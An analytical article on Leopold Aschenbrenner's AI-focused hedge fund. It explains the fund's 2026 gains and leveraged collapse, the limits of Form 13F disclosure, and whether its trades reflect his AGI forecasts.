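By the end of 2025 the largest holding in the fund's filings was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells can power a data centre without a connection to the grid. It also held CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and several Bitcoin miners, whose sites already had large power supplies and could be converted to AI. Goldman read this as a bet that electricity and computing capacity would be scarce enough to hold back the AI boom, and that whoever owned them would profit. The fund also held shares in SanDisk, which makes memory chips for storage, and these had reportedly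 returned more than 800 per cent.

*The Big Lesson from the Implosion* (Kim, 2026) reports that the fund was up 439 per cent at the end of June 2026. A regulatory filing that month listed eight employees. The previous autumn, a former OpenAI colleague of the founder told Goldman that they would not invest with someone so young and inexperienced without "really strong governance in place".

In July investors began to doubt that companies would earn enough from AI to justify their spending on it. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that memory-chip shares fell by about 30 per cent and that the semiconductor industry had its worst month on the stock market since 2002. Aschenbrenner's short positions lost money at the same time. Rival traders worked out what he owned and sold it short, expecting that he would soon have to sell.

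Aschenbrenner had borrowed heavily, and his banks demanded more collateral. He tried to raise cash by selling private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, but that deal failed. Before the market opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of the publicly traded portfolio at more than 10 per cent below its market value. Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders and told his investors that the fund was down 67 per cent for the month. "I take full responsibility for these events," he wrote.

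In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, subpoenaed major Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) cautions that an SEC inquiry does not mean a firm is the focus of an investigation, and that it can end without action. The fund said it would cooperate, and that regulators could be expected to look closely at a well-known fund with such large gains and losses.

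Aschenbrenner made a new bet of about $400 million on 6 August, a week after the sale, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fund returned to the stock market in September. By the end of that month it held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that provides computing for AI, along with smaller stakes in Bitcoin miners and options on memory and power companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

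Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, reported that in November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors. He was considering borrowing again and raising new money in 2027, and he had about 30 employees. A letter he sent to investors, dated 24 November, soon leaked. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, the fund had stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and closed to new money for the time being. Aschenbrenner was hiring a chief risk officer and thought he might one day borrow again, but less than before. He wrote, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

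### How a fall of 19 per cent can cost 67 per cent

Leverage means investing with borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses. Roytburg reports that Aschenbrenner was "leveraged three to four times", and also that he had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. These descriptions don't quite match, because a fund with leverage of 3.5 has borrowed $250 for every $100 its investors have put in, giving it $350 of investments. If it had borrowed $350, its leverage would be 4.5.

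If the lower figure is right and the $350 of investments falls by 19 per cent, it is worth about $283. The fund still owes $250, so its investors have about $33 left of their $100. They have lost 67 per cent, as Aschenbrenner's investors did in July. A fall of 29 per cent would have left them with nothing.

The fund is now in a worse position because it has $283 of investments backed by only $33 of its own money. At this point, or well before it, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or other assets to secure the loan. A fund without spare cash must sell investments. This one would have to sell about $167 worth, well over half of its holdings, to bring its leverage back down to 3.5.

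When a large fund sells to meet a margin call, its sales push prices down further and bring on the next one. Streetwise Professor, a blog on financial markets, compares Aschenbrenner's fund with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that by 1998 was too large to sell without moving the market against itself. Aschenbrenner compared his experience to a bank run.

A forced sale itself adds to the losses. With leverage of 3.5, a 10 per cent market fall, followed by a sale of everything at 10 per cent below the market price, would also cost investors about 67 per cent of their money. The real fund was more complicated, with short positions and private holdings, but the example suggests that his whole portfolio fell less than the memory shares did, because at that leverage a 30 per cent fall across everything he owned would have wiped the fund out.

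The fund made the same kind of bet on SharonAI, but without debt. The company's shares fell 58 per cent in October. If Aschenbrenner still held all of his, the fund lost about $255 million on them, or roughly 2.5 per cent of its assets, but no bank could force him to sell because of the loss.

### What investors gained and how big the fund was

The fund's gain of 439 per cent was for the first six months of 2026, not the whole life of the fund. That gain turned $100 invested at the start of the year into $539 by the end of June, and a 65 per cent loss in the third quarter reduced it to about $189. This matches the letter, in which Aschenbrenner reported a gain of 88.5 per cent for the year to September.

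The 88.5 per cent figure applies only to those invested since January. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left three months later, and would need a 186 per cent gain to break even. The fund took in outside money during the year, so many of its investors probably did much worse than the full-year figure.

Reports of the fund's size differ by more than $20 billion, partly because they measure different things.

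| Reported size | When | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over $4 billion | January 2026 | Investors' money |
| $13.7 billion | March 2026 | Shares and options in its public filing |
| Over $20 billion | Before the July crisis | Investors' money |
| $45 billion | Early July 2026 | Holdings, including some bought with borrowed money |
| About $10 billion | After the sale to Citadel | Investors' money, mostly in private companies |

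The Financial Times, as cited by Hedgeweek, reported the figure of over $20 billion, and *When AI Hype Outran the Money* (Weijin Research, 2026) also describes a $20 billion fund. This fits the returns well, since $4 billion growing by 439 per cent would become almost $22 billion without any new money. The $10 billion left in August, after a loss of 67 per cent, implies a somewhat larger fund of about $30 billion before the loss. New investors could account for the difference.

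The $45 billion seems more likely to have included investments bought on credit than to have been entirely the fund's own money, although Roytburg calls it capital, which would normally exclude borrowed money. If the fund had lost 67 per cent of $45 billion of its own money, it would have had about $15 billion left, and investors would have had to withdraw another $5 billion to bring it down to $10 billion. But leverage of three or four across the whole fund would imply far more than $45 billion in holdings, so the borrowing was perhaps concentrated in part of the portfolio. If this is right, the $35 billion in the title of The Free Press' article overstates the investors' loss, because some of the money repaid loans. They probably lost closer to $20 billion.

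### What Form 13F shows and hides

Most of what outsiders know about Aschenbrenner's trades comes from Form 13F, which managers have 45 days after the end of each quarter to file. The fund's positions as of 31 March 2026 became public on 18 May, by which time he could have sold all of them.

The form covers US-listed shares and options that the manager has bought. It leaves out short positions in shares, stakes in private companies, most foreign listings, swaps (contracts with a bank that pay out according to a share's price), and how much the manager has borrowed. Goldman's statement that derivatives also stay hidden is too broad, because options are derivatives and they made up most of the fund's March filing.

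A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. If a buyer pays $5 for the right to sell a share at $100 and the share falls to $70, the option is worth $30. If the share stays above $100, the option expires and the buyer loses only the $5. On Form 13F, the manager reports the value of the share the option covers, so this $5 purchase would appear as a holding of about $100. It would look like an investment in the company, although it makes money only if its shares fall.

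In March 2026 Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported holdings of $13.68 billion, of which $8.46 billion was put options, counted at the value of the underlying shares. The largest position was on an exchange-traded fund of semiconductor shares ($2.04 billion), followed by Nvidia ($1.57 billion), Oracle, Broadcom and AMD. Nobody outside the hedge fund knows what it paid for the options. At 5 per cent of the value of the shares, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have cost about $420 million.

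*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* explains this rule but still says the portfolio more than doubled in one quarter, from $5.52 billion. The increase came entirely from new puts. Without them, the reported total fell slightly, to $5.2 billion. About $3.8 billion of that was ordinary shares, the largest holdings being Bloom Energy, SanDisk and CoreWeave. Most of the rest was call options, which gain when a share rises.

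The fund also held small amounts of stock in several companies it had bet against by buying puts, including Nvidia and AMD. Anyone who looked only at the list of shares would have wrongly concluded that Aschenbrenner expected those stocks to rise.

### Which bets depended on AGI

In his November letter, Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence in 2028, earlier than the essays' forecast of about 2030. He wrote that Claude would fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November 2027, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter. He expected AI researchers better than any human to follow by the end of 2027. He acknowledged that the curve behind the forecasts for Claude was "an assumption, not a fit".

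Few of his investments require anything so dramatic.

| Investment | If AGI arrives by 2027 | If demand for AI only keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Power, data centres and Bitcoin miners | Should gain | Should gain |
| Memory chips | Should gain | Should gain |
| Short positions in software firms | Should gain | Might gain, if AI can replace some of their products |
| Puts on chip companies | Could gain or lose | Could gain or lose |
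| Anthropic | Should gain a great deal, unless the government takes over | Should gain |

Somebody who thought AGI was 20 years away could have bought Bloom Energy and CoreWeave because technology companies were building data centres faster than utilities could supply them. The short positions in software are better evidence that the fund's founder expects AGI soon, since they would pay off only if AI could do work that people now buy software for. But they don't settle the question, because an AI model can replace a tax program without being able to do an AI researcher's job.

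The chip puts attracted the most attention. One analyst wrote on X that Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top". An investor can expect AGI by 2027 and still think that Nvidia's shares cost too much, so the puts need not mean that he had lost faith in AI. *Every Position* interprets them as insurance, on the view that chip companies' share prices already reflected the AI boom and those of power and data-centre companies did not yet. The letter supports this interpretation, since Aschenbrenner expected Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors even as AI progressed faster than before.

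The puts show that in March he thought a fall in chip shares was likely enough to be worth insuring against. That makes July more surprising, because semiconductor shares then had their largest monthly fall in more than 20 years, and large puts should have paid out a lot if he still had them. Either he had sold them by then or they were much too small relative to what he had borrowed.

#### His own money

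A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had put almost all of his net worth into the fund, so he probably expected it to do well. But he started it in his early twenties, soon after losing his job, and can't have had much to lose compared with what he might gain.

Aschenbrenner's pay may also have encouraged him to take risks. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) summarises a post-mortem in which Aswath Damodaran, a professor of finance at New York University, makes this criticism. Hedge funds traditionally charge 2 per cent of assets a year and 20 per cent of profits. The manager earns $200 million from the profit fee if the fund makes $1 billion, but owes investors nothing if it loses $1 billion. Aschenbrenner's own savings in the fund reduced this imbalance but didn't remove it.

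#### The borrowing

His borrowing shows more confidence than any of his other choices, though not necessarily confidence in AGI. The Free Press describes him as going "full Kelly", a reference to the Kelly criterion, which is a formula for how much to bet each time to make money grow fastest over a long series of bets. For shares, a common version sets leverage equal to the expected return, after borrowing costs, divided by the square of the shares' volatility. If his shares had a volatility of 50 per cent a year, which is plausible for this kind of company, leverage of 3.5 would be right for someone who expected them to return 3.5 × 0.5², or about 88 per cent a year, after borrowing costs.

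There is no evidence that Aschenbrenner used the formula, but it shows roughly how optimistic an investor would have to be for this much debt to make sense. That optimism is about share prices over the next year and has very little bearing on what AI will be able to do by 2027.

The debt fits rather badly with what he had told people to expect. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said on Patel's podcast in June 2024. An investor who believes a gain of that size is a few years away has a strong reason to stay in business until it comes. He put that gain at risk by borrowing so much that one bad month could ruin him. He may have thought such a month very unlikely, or the gains of early 2026 may have made him careless. Damodaran considers early success one of the worst things an investor can learn from.

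#### The Anthropic stake

The fund's stake in Anthropic is the best evidence that its founder was betting on AI's abilities, because an AI lab's value depends on how good its models become, whereas a power company can sell electricity to anyone. The fund bought the stake in early 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion, and the investment has since grown roughly fifteenfold. The Financial Times estimated the stake's value at $5 billion in November, about half of the fund. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by October 2026, so an investor with no belief in superintelligence would also have profited.

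The founder tried to sell $3.5 billion of the stake in July and kept it because the buyers did not go through with the deal. His still having it afterward therefore isn't good evidence of faith, although some people took it that way. The attempted sale isn't good evidence of doubt either, since he was desperate for cash and was selling whatever he could.

The stake fits awkwardly with one part of the essays. Aschenbrenner had forecast that the leading labs would merge into the Project by 2027 or 2028. In the letter he predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of over $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He suggested this could happen if 50,000 companies each spent $20 million a year on Claude. He could hold both views if the Project turned out like the Pentagon's arrangement with Boeing, which makes money for Boeing's shareholders. But someone who seriously expected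 the government to take control of the labs within two years would worry about how much it would pay for them and whether it would let them keep selling to 50,000 customers.

His reported trades don't show whether he believes what he wrote about China, because an investor in American data centres would have made much the same purchases whether he feared a Chinese superintelligence or thought the idea absurd.

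Since July his trades have revealed less about his beliefs. The letter contains a forecast that 80 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will lose most of their value. The obvious way to bet on that is to sell their shares short, which he has stopped doing. The mix of his portfolio is hard to interpret too. In August about 30 per cent was in listed shares and 70 per cent in private companies, and by the time of the letter those proportions had switched, according to now財經's *少年AI股神丨對沖基金SA第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. The switch could reflect a large move back into the stock market, or just Anthropic's recent listing, since reclassifying half of the fund from private to listed would be enough to cause it even if he had bought nothing.

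### Conviction or salesmanship

Douglas defended the fund by arguing that it would get people in finance to listen to Aschenbrenner, whom he imagined saying that he was "literally putting my money where my mouth is". People in finance have heard many predictions about technology, and they pay more attention to someone who will lose money if he is wrong. The DeepSeek episode suggests that the fund did get him listened to, at least by other investors.

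His critics say he profits from the fear and rivalry he promotes. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that many people there were annoyed with him for spreading a story about a race to AGI that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". If people believed him, investors might give him money to manage, other traders might push up the prices of the shares he owned, and a government worried about China might make it easier to build the power plants and data centres he had invested in.

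Of these charges, the one about raising money has the most support. He launched the essays and the fund together and promoted both in the same podcast interview. Some former colleagues suspected he had begun preparing both while still at OpenAI, though they were judging only by how quickly both came out.

The charge about share prices is weaker for 2024. The fund reported only about $250 million of holdings at the end of that year, so Aschenbrenner published the essays before he owned much. Someone who wanted to profit from a secret would have bought first and told people afterwards. This defence no longer applied by 2026, because his followers were copying his purchases and his largest holdings were publicly known.

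In August 2026, days after the sale to Citadel, Aschenbrenner married Avital Balwit, the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. They had met at Bankman-Fried's charity, where he worked in 2022, the year before he joined OpenAI. The marriage gives him another reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but it is not evidence that he is wrong about the company.

The November letter met similar doubts. *מכתב שדלף צופה קפיצת ענק בבינה המלאכותית ב־2027* (בליזובסקי, 2026), an article on an Israeli science website, advised readers to treat the letter's forecasts with caution because its writer had a clear financial interest in them. It also compared the forecasts with official data and found that some did not match, which is a better criticism than the one about motive. An investor who owns Anthropic shares has a reason to exaggerate the company's prospects, but he would also own them if he sincerely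 thought its prospects were excellent, so his owning them doesn't show whether he believes his forecasts.

Some of Aschenbrenner's recommendations, such as a pause at a critical moment and government control of the labs, would have cost him money. A salesman could have left these out, as Altman did in his Senate testimony a year later. But Aschenbrenner had no reason to expect the government to act on them soon, and they made him sound less like a salesman. His motives were probably mixed, and nothing in the fund's records helps tell them apart.

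### Why the returns do not test the forecast

Damodaran argues that an investor with a strong conviction relies on three beliefs: that he knows what something is worth better than the market does, that the market will come round to his view, and that it will do so while he still holds the investment. Only the first concerns AGI, so Aschenbrenner could be right about it and still lose everything if the market comes round only after he has sold.

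Debt makes the third belief much less likely to prove true. Damodaran calls the problem "truncation risk", meaning that lenders can force an investor to sell before events have shown whether the investor was right. He doesn't dispute Aschenbrenner's view of AI, and says that Aschenbrenner knows more about the subject than he ever will. He thinks that with less debt the fund would still have had a bad July but would have survived it comfortably. He doesn't attribute the mistake to Aschenbrenner's age, because Long-Term Capital Management failed in much the same way with two Nobel laureates and some of the most experienced traders on Wall Street.

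The gains are no better a test of Aschenbrenner's beliefs. Damodaran thinks much of the fund's rise and fall may have come from momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while. Aschenbrenner bought what other investors were already buying, in larger amounts and with borrowed money. The fund is two years old, and Damodaran thinks it takes decades to tell a skilful investor from a lucky one.

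A good half-year for the fund should change anyone's mind only a little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI fund with this much debt had a 30 per cent chance of such a gain if AGI was coming by 2027, and a 20 per cent chance if companies only kept building data centres. Someone who had put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent should then raise it to 60 per cent. The collapse should lower that estimate by even less, because a fund with that much debt could fail in either case. Prices fell in July because investors doubted that AI would pay for itself soon enough, which is a separate question from whether a machine can do a researcher's job.

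Elon Musk made a similar point after the letter leaked. He joked on X that the fund should change its name to "Lacking Situational Awareness". A few hours later, he wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that timing matters enormously when prices are so volatile.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks the forecasts themselves, which makes more sense than inferring their accuracy from the fund's returns. The November letter makes this easier because Aschenbrenner attached dates and amounts to what he expects. Most professional investors expect Anthropic to have annualised revenue of between $120 billion and $200 billion at the end of 2027. His forecast of over $1 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI together would require their combined revenue to grow about sevenfold in a little over a year. If Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude does, anyone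 will be able to see by June 2027 whether that share has reached half.
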